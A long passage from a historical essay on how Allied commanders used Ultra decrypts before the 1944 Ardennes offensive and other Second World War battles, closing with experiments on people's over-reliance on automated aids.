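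*A New View of Pearl Harbor* attributes the surprise to a shortage of codebreakers rather than to Japanese silence or deception. The Japanese navy was using at least seven cipher systems, and the US Navy was not reading any of them consistently because it had assigned most of its codebreakers and linguists to diplomatic messages. Hanyok's own evidence supports part of this. Tokyo broadcast orders and intelligence to the carriers throughout their voyage, and the carriers listened without replying. An American who could read the code might therefore have learned of the attack even though the ships were silent.

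Layton told the committee that someone who was "reading enough of [the enemy's] systems", as the Americans had been before the battle of Midway in 1942, could prevent a surprise. An officer who could not find out how much his side was reading could still reasonably use the silence. If he thought his source equally likely to catch 90 per cent of attacks or 20 per cent, he could use the average, 55 per cent. The silence would then have cut a 10 per cent chance of attack to about 5 per cent, and a single patrol's report would have raised it to 20 per cent.

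## How four headquarters used the same intelligence

In 1944 intelligence staffs handled patrol reports before they reached a commander, and the staffs differed in how much they let Ultra shape those reports. The four headquarters compared here are SHAEF, Bradley's 12th Army Group below it, and two of Bradley's armies. General Courtney Hodges's First Army held the front that the Germans attacked, and Patton's Third Army was its neighbour to the south. If relying on Ultra led staffs to neglect other sources, the staff that let Ultra most influence how it used those sources should have made the worst judgments.

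The Ultra representatives at 12th Army Group, First Army and Third Army described their work in reports of May 1945, which Van Doren summarizes and the US National Archives holds as SRH-023. The NSA synthesis leaves out the officers who served at SHAEF, so methods can be compared at only three of the four headquarters.

### Three ways of handling Ultra

Van Doren lists 20 posts with access to Ultra at 12th Army Group, ten at Third Army and three at First Army. He is unsure whether two air force posts at First Army also had access.

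At 12th Army Group, Lieutenant Colonels Charles Murnane and Samuel Orr ran the Ultra office. They briefed Bradley and his senior staff at 09:45 and gave a less formal briefing at 11:30 to the officers who worked on the details, including the chiefs of the terrain, supply and order-of-battle branches. Order of battle is the record of enemy units, their locations and their strength. The officer who keeps it strongly influences how a staff interprets a prisoner's statement or a report of engines at night.

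Bradley's order-of-battle chief had access to Ultra and used it to guide the interpretation of "open" sources, meaning all sources other than Ultra. He also controlled the tenor of the periodic summaries and stopped reports that contradicted what Ultra had established.

Koch, the G-2 of Third Army, did not let his order-of-battle officer see Ultra. That officer worked out the German dispositions from prisoners, captured documents and other open sources, and Koch then compared the result with Ultra. Captain George Church described this rule in his report, but he joined Third Army only in March 1945. Warrack Wallace, who served there from mid-August to mid-September 1944, saw the same practice, so it was very probably in force in December 1944.

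Wallace also saw the drawbacks of keeping Ultra from the ordinary intelligence staff. One morning the staff reported identifying five German divisions opposite Third Army. Koch told Patton that Ultra had placed two of them a week earlier, two more three days earlier and the last one the day before. Twice the staff put divisions in France that were actually in Italy, because they had questioned prisoners who had strayed from their old units, and they took about a week to correct the mistake. Colleagues urged Koch to let the staff see Ultra to avoid such trouble, but he thought this unwise.

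Church wrote that Koch used Ultra to check the open sources, so Koch presumably believed Ultra when the two disagreed about where a division was. On such questions he would usually have reached the same answer as Bradley's staff, only more slowly. The rule mattered more when Ultra contained nothing on a subject. An officer who had never seen Ultra could not be reassured by the absence of decrypts, and would plot a new division opposite VIII Corps whether or not a decrypt had mentioned it.

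Most Ultra officers would have disagreed with Koch. According to the NSA synthesis, the head of the order-of-battle section was one of the three officers they most often wanted to clear for Ultra, because he was well placed to combine it with other evidence. They could cite the Colmar pocket, an area of Alsace that the Germans still held early in 1945. Agents persistently reported large German forces there, but Ultra contradicted the reports, and the Allies avoided committing most of the US Seventh Army to the area. In the Ardennes, the habit of discounting reports that Ultra did not support would have worked against the Allies.

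At First Army, Colonel Dickson handled Ultra himself. Twice a day he showed the signals to Hodges and the chief of staff, unsorted and without comment. Lieutenant Colonel Adolph Rosengarten, the Ultra representative, also had ordinary duties on Dickson's staff and never briefed Hodges directly. Dickson did not begin accepting a written summary from him until early December. It explained whether the situation had changed and why, and Dickson read it aloud to Hodges. Rosengarten judged that "in the main" Ultra had resolved questions about the enemy, but only when he could combine it with other intelligence. He thought Dickson's personality and weak influence among Hodges's senior staff had limited the use of Ultra. Pogue adds that Dickson resisted having OSS agents attached to his headquarters.

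Patton's headquarters differed from the others because somebody there was still assessing the enemy without Ultra. Patton did not ignore Ultra, though. Zabecki (2024), in *The Untold Story of Patton at Bastogne*, writes that he never relied heavily on it, but Church found that Third Army's plans took full account of it. Patton had attended a special Ultra briefing every morning since the German counter-attack at Avranches in August.

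### What each headquarters expected

| Headquarters and G-2 | Estimate | What the commander did before 16 December |
|---|---|---|
| SHAEF, Major General Kenneth Strong | 7 December: the German reserve could break the Allied line, possibly at VIII Corps in the Ardennes | Eisenhower left the line as it was; Strong went to warn Bradley |
| 12th Army Group, Sibert | 12 December: attrition was wearing the Germans out | Bradley had asked for an armoured division on the 10th and did not get it; he made no change after Strong's visit |
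| First Army, Dickson | 10 December: an all-out armoured counter-attack, with its focus north of the Ardennes | Hodges kept his dispositions, and Dickson went on leave |
| Third Army, Koch | 9 December: German forces were assembling opposite VIII Corps; 10 December: a spoiling offensive was probable | Patton went on preparing his own offensive and ordered contingency plans |

Ten days before Patton was due to attack on the Saar, Koch told him in a briefing that only five of the fifteen panzer divisions in the west were still in contact with the Allies in mid-November. On 18 November alone, aircraft had seen 226 trains north of the area where Third Army planned to advance. The Seventh Army had reported on 2 December that the Panzer Lehr Division had left the line. By 7 December the Germans were holding at least thirteen divisions in reserve.

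Koch then compared the sectors and counted nine German divisions opposite VIII Corps, four in the line and five behind it. According to Zabecki, this was almost three more than faced the whole of Third Army. Van Doren says it was two and a half times as many, which seems less likely because it would leave fewer than four German divisions facing an army on the attack. The G-2 of VIII Corps estimated on the same day that he faced only four divisions, the number Koch placed in the line.

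Other headquarters had much of the same intelligence. SHAEF had followed the formation of the Sixth Panzer Army, and First Army knew of armoured units near Bitburg. Koch's contribution was to ask why so many divisions were opposite the quietest part of the front.

The U.S. Army's *Third Army G2 Predicts Battle of the Bulge, 9 December 1944* describes a short silence after the briefing, then a discussion, which Patton ended by saying, "We'll be in a position to meet whatever happens." He wanted limited outline planning to begin at once but would not let it distract from his offensive. Van Doren's source for the briefing is Koch's own memoir, which might make the warning sound clearer than it was. But Zabecki quotes Patton's remark from his diary for that day, so Koch had certainly said something that called for a precaution.

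On 12 December Patton told his chief of staff and his operations officer to plan a counter-attack in case the Germans broke into VIII Corps. On the 15th he asked them to plan to turn the army ninety degrees, into Luxembourg, and attack north. By then Koch's analysts had traced two German assembly areas, one between Düsseldorf and Cologne and the other around Gerolstein in the Eifel, where the Germans moved only at night.

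Patton still misjudged the attack. When Bradley telephoned on 16 December to take the 10th Armored Division from him, Patton objected, then wrote in his diary that Bradley "took counsel of his fears". He told a corps commander to engage the 4th Armored Division so heavily that nobody could pull it out of the line. He later admitted that this showed how little he had appreciated the seriousness of the attack. On the 17th he decided that the northern attack was the real one, and by midnight on the 18th part of the 4th Armored was on the road north. Although he had not expected an offensive on this scale, the plans saved him time.

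Dickson's Estimate No. 37 is the most famous warning of the four. He wrote that German strategy rested on exhausting the Allied offensive and then counter-attacking "with armor, between the Roer and the Erft", two rivers west of Cologne. He mentioned a build-up around Bitburg and Wittlich, and he had a captured order asking for soldiers who spoke "the American dialect". He had also noticed that new prisoners were in unusually high spirits and eager to return to the fight. He placed the focal point between Roermond and Schleiden, a stretch that covered part of the British Second Army's front, all of the US Ninth Army's and less than half of First Army's. As Pogue points out in *The Winter Counteroffensives*, its southern end lay slightly north of the Ardennes, so Hodges had no reason to move troops south.

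Dickson had given a similar warning in mid-November, when he expected the Germans to stake everything on an attack in the north, probably between Aachen and Venlo. That attack had not come. But Rosengarten said the December estimate was meant to warn that the Sixth Panzer Army was still uncommitted and available, and Dickson was right about that.

Dickson's estimate also contains a mistake that better use of Ultra might have prevented. He wrote that Rundstedt was "obviously" conducting operations "without the benefit of intuition", a joke about Hitler's instinct, but the October decrypts had shown that Hitler was in charge of the panzer refit. Dickson read out signals unsorted, which made this hard to notice, though Bradley's staff sorted them carefully and made the same mistake.

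Dickson's superiors were reluctant to listen to him. Pogue records that he got along poorly with First Army's chief of staff and its chief of operations. Some colleagues also discounted his forecasts because he tended to place units on the Western Front that were known to be elsewhere. Koch's ordinary staff had made similar errors, but Koch used Ultra to correct them. On 11 December Bedell Smith, Eisenhower's chief of staff, demanded that Sibert get Dickson "straightened out", in Van Doren's words.

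Van Doren, following a later history of the battle, has Dickson studying new reports with Hodges late on 14 December and exclaiming, "It is the Ardennes!" Nobody followed this up, and the next day Dickson went on a leave that he had put off several times. In Pogue's version, Dickson claimed after the war that he had expected the attack by the 17th at the latest. Hodges prompted Pogue to ask him where he had been when it came. Dickson had been in Paris, and First Army had needed some hours to find him. The two accounts are compatible, but Dickson would probably have stayed if he had been sure of an attack within three days.

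Sibert's summary of 12 December was the most optimistic of the estimates. He told Pogue that nobody was reading his reports, so his staff had asked Major Ralph Ingersoll, a well-known editorial writer, to liven them up. Pogue remembered that the summary began, "The enemy has had it." Van Doren attributed the tone to the quarrel with Montgomery, and neither explanation involves Ultra. Sibert did believe the conclusion, however, since he defended it two days later when Strong came to see Bradley.

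Strong arrived a week after writing his own estimate. Bradley answered that he was aware of the danger and had earmarked divisions to move into the Ardennes if the enemy attacked there, then dismissed Strong with "Let them come!"

It is hard to judge how clear Strong's warning was. After the war Smith telephoned Pogue on Strong's behalf and said that Strong had told him exactly what would happen, but that he, Smith, had paid no attention. Pogue doubted that Smith meant him to accept this fully. In his official history, Pogue wrote only that Strong was worried about German movements towards the Ardennes and towards Strasbourg, some 200 kilometres apart, and gave "some warning" to Eisenhower and Bradley.

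As a rough test of an intelligence officer's claim to have given warning, Pogue proposed asking whether the commander changed his dispositions at once. He added that the test needs caution, because a commander may ignore a good warning and an intelligence officer who lists everything the enemy could do can always point afterwards to the item that came true. None of the four G-2s passes this test. Even Patton's troops were still moving into position for the Saar offensive on 16 December.

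### What happened to reports from the front

Pogue's collation showed that the Allies held many of the signs of a build-up, but in the last three days before the attack, much of the new evidence stopped well short of an army headquarters. Van Doren went through six books on the battle and counted the front-line reports of German preparations that they cite for 13 to 15 December. Of 24 reports, 4 reached First Army and only 1 reached 12th Army Group. The sample is biased, since historians like to tell of ignored warnings, and a routine report that was properly passed up was less likely to get into a book. Even so, Sibert's staff probably had few such reports to weigh when they defended their estimate on the 14th.

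Captain Joe Soya was one of the men whose warnings were not passed on. He commanded a company of the 28th Division overlooking the river Our, in the middle of the VIII Corps front. He told Van Doren in 1982 that German patrols kept probing his position and vanishing as soon as his men made contact, and that he heard heavy vehicles moving every night. On 13 December he asked his new battalion commander to report this. The commander replied that it could not be true because this was a quiet area, and asked whether Soya was getting nervous. Soya's company went into reserve the next day.

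The battalion commander did not know about Ultra, so he cannot have relied on it directly. His idea of a quiet area could have come from higher headquarters, but the sector had been quiet for weeks, as anyone serving there could see. According to Van Doren's chronology, Middleton, the corps commander, told the commander of the Ninth Army on 5 December that the Germans were now building up in front of him instead of rotating their units. Several days later, Middleton's own G-2 was still explaining the new divisions as a rotation.

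The radio intelligence lieutenant who held back his platoon's map of eight German divisions is a better example of Ultra's indirect influence, because he rejected the map after checking it against order-of-battle records from higher headquarters. The officer responsible for such records at 12th Army Group had been removing whatever conflicted with Ultra, so the records the lieutenant trusted could have missed what Ultra missed. But nobody has traced the wrong entries to Ultra, and some may just have been out of date. Koch's rule kept one headquarters' records independent, but it could not stop a junior officer from withholding his own evidence before it reached that headquarters.

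One division, the 4th Infantry, did get a warning. It held the southern end of the VIII Corps front, close to Bradley's forward headquarters in Luxembourg City. On 13 December its G-2 briefed the commander, Major General Raymond Barton, on a large build-up around Bitburg, and Barton sent him to consult Sibert's staff. His report alarmed Barton, who ordered men in the rear rest areas back to their units and on the 15th planned counter-attacks with his regimental commanders. This was the day after Sibert had defended his optimism to Strong. The staff at 12th Army Group evidently still had disturbing information and would share it with an officer who came to ask.

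### Why the comparison proves less than it seems to

The ranking seems to support Koch's method. His staff kept the open sources separate from Ultra and came closest to the truth, while Bradley's staff let Ultra govern how they read those sources and produced the worst estimate. Van Doren, who blames Bradley himself, draws almost the opposite lesson from the same reports and praises the 12th Army Group staff for using Ultra thoroughly.

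Either lesson is hard to draw from a few headquarters that differed in much besides their handling of Ultra. The most important difference is that the Germans did not attack Third Army. Koch was warning Patton about a weakness in another army's line, which Patton had already criticized in his diary. Patton could accept the warning with some extra staff work. Bradley and Hodges would have had to take divisions from offensives they had planned for weeks and admit that they had left VIII Corps too thin.

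The men also had different attitudes to intelligence. Patton had served two tours as an intelligence officer between the wars, whereas Bradley wrote in his first memoir that he had carefully avoided such a posting. Dickson had been Bradley's G-2 in North Africa and expected to follow him to the army group, but Bradley chose Sibert. Pogue found that Dickson and Sibert each later insisted that he had been right about the Ardennes and the other wrong. The Center of Military History's *A Command Post at War*, a study of First Army headquarters, explains that historians have written about commanders' personalities and styles but rarely about how their command posts worked. The evidence on Koch's rule is correspondingly thin, consisting mainly of a few pages by officers who admired him.

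The details also contradict the ranking. On 10 December a terrain expert at 12th Army Group suggested that the Germans were hiding a build-up by moving two divisions through the Eifel for every one they left there. He may have been the chief of the terrain branch, who heard Ultra decrypts every day. Strong's staff named VIII Corps in writing. So did the intelligence staff of the First Allied Airborne Army, which picked the Ardennes in its summaries from 2 December and which most comparisons leave out. Dickson used Ultra least and put the attack in the wrong place.

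Koch's precaution was still sensible, because it gave him a way to notice what Ultra had missed. Even so, four days after his briefing, his staff fell back on the common assumption that the Sixth Panzer Army would fight near Aachen.

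## Other battles in which Ultra was silent, late or ignored

If confidence in Ultra's coverage caused the surprise in the Ardennes, other gaps in Ultra should also have led to surprises, at least when commanders did not know about them. Commanders who knew of a gap should have turned to other sources and done better. If the staffs were instead surprised because they misread the intelligence they had, they should also have made mistakes when decrypts were plentiful. The campaigns in North Africa, the Atlantic and north-west Europe include all three situations.

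### Rommel's attacks in the desert

Rommel attacked in Libya in the spring of 1941, soon after arriving, and reached the Egyptian frontier by mid-April. Hinsley says that Ultra did nothing to avert the surprise. Bletchley was reading only the air force's Enigma keys there, and all the Italian service ciphers had become unreadable. *SIGINT successes and failures*, an article from the friends of an intelligence museum, calls it a myth that Bletchley kept the War Office informed of every German move in North Africa.

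Deutsch describes another problem, which better codebreaking would not have solved. Rommel did not always obey the orders that the British decrypted, and he sometimes abandoned his own stated plans when he saw an opportunity. An authentic order to stay on the defensive could therefore be a poor guide to what he would do. Deutsch says that Ultra's readers learned from experience not to mistake "word for deed" and gradually became better at judging which messages to take at face value.

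Bennett and Hinsley disagreed about how far commanders trusted Ultra in this period. Bennett thought that British generals at first paid it little attention because a cover story attributed it to a secret agent, and they distrusted agents. Hinsley, reviewing Bennett's *Ultra and Mediterranean Strategy 1941-1945* in the London Review of Books, replied that nearly all recipients soon learned the truth, and he blamed the scarcity of German army decrypts instead. Either explanation weakens the case that over-reliance on Ultra caused the surprises of 1941, since Bennett's would rule it out and Hinsley's makes it unnecessary.

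The surprise of January 1942 is closer to that of December 1944. From mid-September to the end of November 1941, Bletchley read the army keys that Rommel's forces used in Africa and in their messages to Rome and Berlin. Helped by these decrypts and by attacks on his supply ships, the British drove Rommel back to El Agheila in Libya by the end of the year. Bletchley lost the army keys early in December. On 21 January Rommel attacked again, surprised the British, and by 6 February had forced them back to Gazala.

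The British, like the Allies three years later, had lost most of their army decrypts after a successful advance and shortly before a German attack. But Hinsley does not say whether their staffs expected Ultra to warn them, so there is no direct evidence of false confidence. Rommel also had good intelligence, because the Germans read the cipher of the American military attaché in Cairo from January to June 1942.

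Ultra gave the British a month's notice that Rommel meant to attack in May 1942, but nothing about his plan or the movements that might have revealed it, and they lost the battle of Gazala. From early June Bletchley read both army keys with an average delay of 24 hours, and Hinsley thinks the commands in the Middle East then received more timely information than any force had in any other land campaign of the war. They still lost Tobruk and retreated to El Alamein, because they took time to learn how to use the information.

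### The misplaced forecast in Tunisia

In February 1943 the Allies in Tunisia knew the Germans were about to attack but expected the main attack in the wrong place. They held a line along the Eastern Dorsal, a mountain chain running north and south through central Tunisia. General Kenneth Anderson, who led the British First Army, commanded the whole front. The US II Corps under Major General Lloyd Fredendall held the south, opposite the pass at Faïd, which the Germans had taken at the end of January.

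In his NSA history, Howe describes a decrypted order of 24 January from Kesselring's headquarters. It provided for a mobile force, built around the headquarters of the 21st Panzer Division, to drive towards the Allied base at Tébessa, just inside Algeria. Howe also describes decrypts suggesting that the plan was not firm. By mid-February Eisenhower's intelligence staff in Algiers had concluded that the main attack would come west from Kairouan, towards the northern part of the chain. Their chief, the British Brigadier Eric Mockler-Ferryman, thought any attack through Faïd would be a feint.

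Ultra's coverage was poor at the time. According to Hinsley, Bletchley was reading the key for messages between the German army and Rome with considerable delay. It did not read the key the army used within Tunisia until February, and then only irregularly. On 11 February the Axis command changed its plan of operations because it had learned that the Americans did not intend to continue their advance. Bletchley deciphered the message about the change on the 14th, as the attack began.

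The Germans had revised their plans more than once. Howe's official history of the campaign, published in 1957 when he could not mention Ultra, describes the changes in the chapter *The Enemy Strikes at U.S. II Corps*. The Italian high command first ordered an attack on Gafsa, in the south. On 9 February, Kesselring, Rommel and General Hans-Jürgen von Arnim, who commanded the other Axis army in Tunisia, met and decided to strike first through Faïd at the village of Sidi Bou Zid. Rommel would attack Gafsa afterwards.

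After taking Sidi Bou Zid, von Arnim also planned to move most of the 10th Panzer Division north along the western side of the mountains, seize the gaps at Fondouk and Pichon, and roll up the Allied line. Mockler-Ferryman's forecast may therefore have been based on authentic messages about this move, in which case he mistook the second stage of the German plan for the first.

The position of the 10th Panzer Division made his forecast more plausible. Most of the division had been near Kairouan, opposite the northern passes, and it moved south to Faïd by night. Even after the attack had started, Colonel Dickson, then the G-2 of II Corps, reported that the division did "not seem to have moved south". Prisoners taken the same day proved that at least part of it had.

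Other staffs made different forecasts. Dickson had expected the main attack at Gafsa, with a large diversion in the north. The War Department's intelligence staff in Washington predicted a major attack along the line from Sfax to Tébessa, the direction the Germans took through Faïd, and a lesser one from Kairouan. Evans (2016), a US Army officer, emphasizes in the monograph *The Battle of Kasserine Pass* that Eisenhower and Anderson knew about Ultra and Fredendall did not. Fredendall expected an attack in the south but could not persuade Anderson, who thought that Ultra confirmed his own view. Fredendall was thus nearer the truth than Eisenhower and Anderson, though his G-2, Dickson, had also predicted the wrong place.

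Anderson kept Combat Command B, which had 110 of the US 1st Armored Division's 202 medium tanks, farther north under his own control. Combat Command B's commander, Brigadier General Paul Robinett, had sent reconnaissance into the Eastern Dorsal and found no sign of a major build-up. According to Warfare History Network's *Battle of Kasserine Pass*, Robinett said that Anderson refused to believe him, but that Eisenhower believed him and promised to act the next day.

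In the Ardennes, officers played down evidence of German troops because Ultra had not reported an attack. Here, if Robinett's account is right, Anderson dismissed evidence that no troops were present because he believed Ultra had indicated an attack. In both cases, officers gave Ultra too much weight against reports from the ground, but Anderson's error did not result from Ultra's silence.

On 13 February First Army warned its units that the attack would come the next day. Eisenhower went forward that night as far as Sidi Bou Zid and thought the Allied dispositions were as good as they could be until the attack developed. First Army had also passed on a report that Rommel had just had an operation in a hospital in Tunis, but he was east of Faïd that day, going over the plan with von Arnim.

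The Germans attacked on the morning of the 14th with the 10th and 21st Panzer Divisions, which had about 200 tanks between them. They drove the Americans out of Sidi Bou Zid before dark and cut off the infantry on the nearby hills. Evans records that an American battalion of 51 Sherman tanks counter-attacked and lost 44. Anderson then released one tank battalion from Combat Command B, and the Germans destroyed it too.

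The wrong forecast only partly caused the defeat. Fredendall had chosen the hill positions without visiting them, and the troops there could not support one another. According to the official history, the American division would have been a formidable opponent if concentrated, but its tanks had thinner armour and shorter-ranged guns than the Germans'.

Eisenhower replaced Mockler-Ferryman. Howe prints the reasons from the diary that Captain Harry Butcher, Eisenhower's naval aide, kept for him. Eisenhower thought Mockler-Ferryman had "relied too heavily upon one source of information", meaning the intercepts, and wanted a G-2 who was "never satisfied with his information" and would use spies, reconnaissance and any other means to get more. Butcher also recorded that the British General Bernard Paget, who had earlier dismissed Mockler-Ferryman for lack of imagination, suggested replacing him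 with Kenneth Strong, a former military attaché in Berlin.

The diary blames the error on both a misinterpretation of the German messages and the neglect of other sources. The second charge has some support, since the diary says air observation had plainly shown tanks and troops massing near Sidi Bou Zid. But it adds that the Germans had hidden many more tanks, so an officer who gave full weight to the aircraft reports might still have expected a minor attack there.

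Hinsley's account of the campaign does not strongly support the charge. He says that Ultra had little influence on the Tunisian fronts away from the Mareth line, the fortified position in the south, and that the other sources there were also performing poorly. Mockler-Ferryman therefore had less to fall back on than Eisenhower implied. Hinsley wrote in the London Review of Books that some questions about Kasserine, including how far error or inexperience was to blame, would probably never be settled. Evans notes that nobody knows exactly which decrypts Eisenhower and Anderson received, so it is impossible to say how reasonable the northern forecast was.

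Eisenhower also had a personal stake in this explanation, much as Bradley did later, because he had inspected the front and accepted the dispositions a few hours before the attack. But he recorded it privately within days and acted on it by replacing his G-2, which makes his charge better evidence than a memoir written decades later.

Ultra was more useful the following week. Rommel broke through the Kasserine Pass on 20 February, and the Italian high command had ordered him to go north towards Le Kef instead of west to Tébessa. Decrypts revealed the order, and Allied reinforcements hurried to Thala, on his route. He stopped short of the town and decided on 22 February to withdraw.

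The Allies had also received a report the previous night that the German armour was about to retreat, a day before it did. According to *The Enemy Is Turned Back*, a later chapter of the same official history, First Army and II Corps still failed to recognize the retreat for more than a day. Some of Anderson's troops fell back from Sbiba, another defended position, and left it open for about 24 hours. When the Allies counter-attacked at Kasserine on 25 February, the Germans had gone.

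Rommel next attacked the British Eighth Army at Medenine, in southern Tunisia, on 6 March. Bletchley was reading the older keys that his formations used, which gave good notice of his plans. Rommel lost about a quarter of his tanks and broke off the attack. Ultra was not the only difference between the two battles. Field intelligence and air reconnaissance were also working well at Medenine, and Eighth Army had far more experience of fighting Rommel than the Americans had.

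### Blackouts that the Allies recognized

Early in 1942 the Germans replaced the U-boat key with a new one, Triton, and the Allies could hardly overlook the loss. According to HistoryNet, the decrypts of U-boat traffic stopped just as the coast of the United States became open to attack. The Allies could still find U-boats by taking bearings on their transmissions, but this was only a limited help.

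Losses at sea also made gaps in intelligence easy to measure, because the Admiralty could count the ships sunk where no U-boat had been reported. The men routing convoys therefore had less reason than an army staff to treat an absence of reports as a sign of safety.

Knowing about the gap did not keep the ships safe, because the Allies had no good substitute for the decrypts. After Bletchley broke the new key in December 1942, losses dropped markedly until the end of February 1943 even though the Germans had more U-boats on patrol, which suggests that the missing intelligence itself had mattered a great deal. By March there were too many U-boats for convoys to steer around, even with Ultra, and the Allies had to defeat them with stronger escorts and aircraft.

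A good warning didn't help if its recipient ignored it. HistoryNet describes a convoy of tankers carrying aviation fuel from Trinidad. The Allies rerouted it south of the Azores because decrypts had revealed U-boats to the north. The convoy's commander went north anyway, where the weather was better for refuelling his escorts, and only two of the tankers reached port. He had recently worked in the Admiralty section that routed convoys, so he probably had some idea why it had changed his route.

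France before 1944 best shows the benefit of knowing about a gap in Ultra's coverage. Because the Germans used landlines, Ultra could not show whether their forces there would be too strong for an invasion. In mid-1943 Allied planners set limits on the German strength that their proposed landing could face, then looked for evidence from the French resistance, agents, captured documents and air photographs. All of it suggested that the Germans would exceed the limits and were strengthening the coastal defences.

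In January 1944 the Allies doubled the length of the invasion front and increased the assault force and the rate of reinforcement. A few weeks later Bletchley began reading new German ciphers in the west, and the decrypts confirmed and greatly expanded what other sources had reported about German divisions. The planners had been right not to take Ultra's earlier silence as a sign that France was weakly held.

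The invasion planners had advantages that the staffs of December 1944 lacked. They were planning their own attack, which they could postpone or enlarge, and they had months to collect evidence. They also had to assume that the Germans would resist an invasion, whereas Bradley's staff could believe that a beaten army would stay where it was. The planners' caution about the beaches may have owed as much to these circumstances as to any understanding of Ultra's coverage.

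Hinsley says that Ultra played no part in planning the November 1942 landings in Morocco and Algeria, although Howe records that decrypts about German reconnaissance aircraft helped the planners route the convoys. With little help from Ultra, the Allies were too cautious about Morocco, where they sent more troops than necessary, and too confident about Tunisia, where they badly underestimated how many troops the Germans could send.

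### Arnhem and Alsace

In September 1944 Ultra provided a specific warning before Operation Market Garden, Montgomery's attempt to cross the Rhine at Arnhem in the Netherlands. On the 5th Bletchley supplied a decrypt showing that Army Group B had ordered four panzer divisions, including the 9th and 10th SS, the previous afternoon to keep their battleworthy elements in action and send the rest to refit in the area of Venlo, Arnhem and 's-Hertogenbosch. A second message confirmed this on the 6th. Soon afterwards the Dutch underground reported SS panzer units refitting near Arnhem.

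The British 1st Airborne Division landed at Arnhem on 17 September, met the German armour, and withdrew its survivors across the Rhine just over a week later. HistoryNet argues that the Allied commanders should have seen that the operation was unlikely to succeed, and singles out the officers at Montgomery's headquarters who had access to Ultra.

HistoryNet makes the warning sound clearer than it was. The three towns are 50 to 70 kilometres apart, so the decrypt did not place any division in Arnhem itself. It also referred to the parts of the divisions that were unfit for battle. A staff officer could reasonably have concluded that worn-out units were resting somewhere in the southern or eastern Netherlands. The Dutch reports made the warning serious because they came from an independent source and pointed to Arnhem.

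Over-reliance on Ultra cannot explain this failure. If the staff had treated Ultra as infallible, they would have taken the decrypt seriously, especially once the Dutch confirmed it. A more likely common cause of this failure and the Ardennes surprise is the belief that the German army was nearly finished, which in the autumn of 1944 made it easy to discount German tanks whether Ultra reported them or not.

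HistoryNet suggests that accurate decrypts could also encourage such optimism. In 1943 they correctly showed that American bombing was hurting the German fighter force. This may have persuaded Lieutenant General Ira Eaker, commander of the Eighth Air Force, to attack the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt again that October, when he lost sixty bombers. He could learn of the enemy's losses from the messages, but not how many of his own aircraft the remaining fighters would shoot down.

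The Allies did better in Alsace, where the Germans attacked the US Seventh Army late on 31 December 1944. The Seventh Army had stretched its line when Patton's army turned north towards Bastogne. Pogue noted that the Allies had some information from Ultra this time, but that the Ardennes offensive had also put them on their guard.

The German raids on Allied airfields the next morning are a slightly better test, because all the air commands in Belgium had been through the same fortnight. The one that flew dawn patrols because of an Ultra warning fared better than others, but it is unclear whether the others received the same warning.

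### How far the cases resemble the Ardennes

| Case | What Ultra supplied beforehand | Did its users know what was missing? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, spring 1941 | Air force messages only | Unclear | Surprise |
| Libya, January 1942 | No army messages for about six weeks | Unclear | Surprise |
| Tunisia, February 1943 | Some army messages, often late | Apparently not | Right day, wrong place |
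| Medenine, March 1943 | Good notice of Rommel's plans | Little was missing | Successful defence |
| Atlantic, 1942 | No U-boat messages from February to December | Yes | Heavy losses |
| France, to the end of 1943 | Almost nothing on German strength | Yes | Other sources used, plan enlarged |
| Arnhem, September 1944 | An order to refit panzer divisions in the area | Little was missing | Warning discounted |
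| Alsace, New Year 1945 | Some warning | Unclear | Better prepared |

The table suggests that the Allies were likely to be surprised when they lacked army messages and less likely when they had them, as one would expect. This pattern doesn't show whether Ultra gave them false confidence. The third column bears on that question, but its evidence is the weakest. Tunisia is the only case with a contemporary statement that somebody trusted Ultra too much, and the problem there was that Ultra seemed to warn of an attack in the wrong place. No case apart from the Ardennes has good evidence that a staff took Ultra's silence as a sign of safety.

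The two gaps in Ultra that the Allies clearly recognized had very different results. In France they had other sources and time to use them, but in the Atlantic they had almost nothing else. Knowing about a gap seems to have helped only where the Allies had other ways to fill it. In December 1944 the staffs were better placed than the Admiralty had been, because they had patrols, prisoners and a limited number of reconnaissance aircraft, so a warning about Ultra's army coverage might have done some good.

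The choice of cases limits these conclusions. Historians remember these battles because somebody was surprised or narrowly escaped being surprised. On many other days a key went unread, the staff assumed nothing was about to happen, and nothing did. Those days left little trace, so nobody can calculate how often an unrecognized gap led to trouble. The conclusions also depend on judgments about which gaps were recognized, made by people who knew the results.

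The cases are not independent, since some of the same officers appear in several of them. Dickson, who relied on his own estimates in 1944, had served in Tunisia under headquarters that had Ultra but misjudged where the attack would come. That experience may have encouraged his later dislike of outside intelligence, though he was wrong on both occasions. Eisenhower chose Strong to avoid another failure like Mockler-Ferryman's, and Strong was the G-2 at SHAEF in December 1944. In his talk on the *Ardennes Campaign*, Pogue recalled that Montgomery's intelligence chief meant to call Strong the "Chinless Horror" and considered him the least informed of them all. Yet Strong's staff had named the VIII Corps sector as a possible target.

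## What experiments show about people who rely on accurate aids

Experimenters decide which events happen and which of them an aid reports, so they can measure how often a gap in a source leads to mistakes. The wartime records cannot show this. Since the early 1990s psychologists have used such experiments to study omission errors, in which a person misses an event because an aid did not flag it.

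### Flight simulators in the 1990s

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment in 1999. Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft on a computer. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target, press a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map, and respond when a gauge went into the red. For half of them, an automated aid announced the events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave six false instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters had warned these students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and had told them that the gauges and map were always right.

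Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the six unannounced events, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. They also followed about two in three of the false instructions.

The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for students without it, because they did much better on the 88 events that it announced correctly. But they would have been better off without the aid if each of the six events it failed to announce had mattered more than about three times as much as any other event. A commander would give a surprise offensive far more weight than that.

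In a questionnaire afterwards, these students estimated on average that the aid had announced 81 per cent of events, when the true figure was 94 per cent. They knew that the aid had gaps, and even overestimated them, but still did not watch the gauges closely enough. This casts some doubt on the idea that Ultra's users went wrong only because nobody told them how much German traffic Bletchley could read.

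Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied how an aid's reliability affects the person supervising it. Forty people steered and managed fuel by hand in a simulator while an automated routine watched for malfunctions. For some, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high, and for others its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant routine were much worse than the others at noticing malfunctions the routine had missed. When monitoring was the only task, people noticed these missed malfunctions very efficiently, however reliable the routine was.

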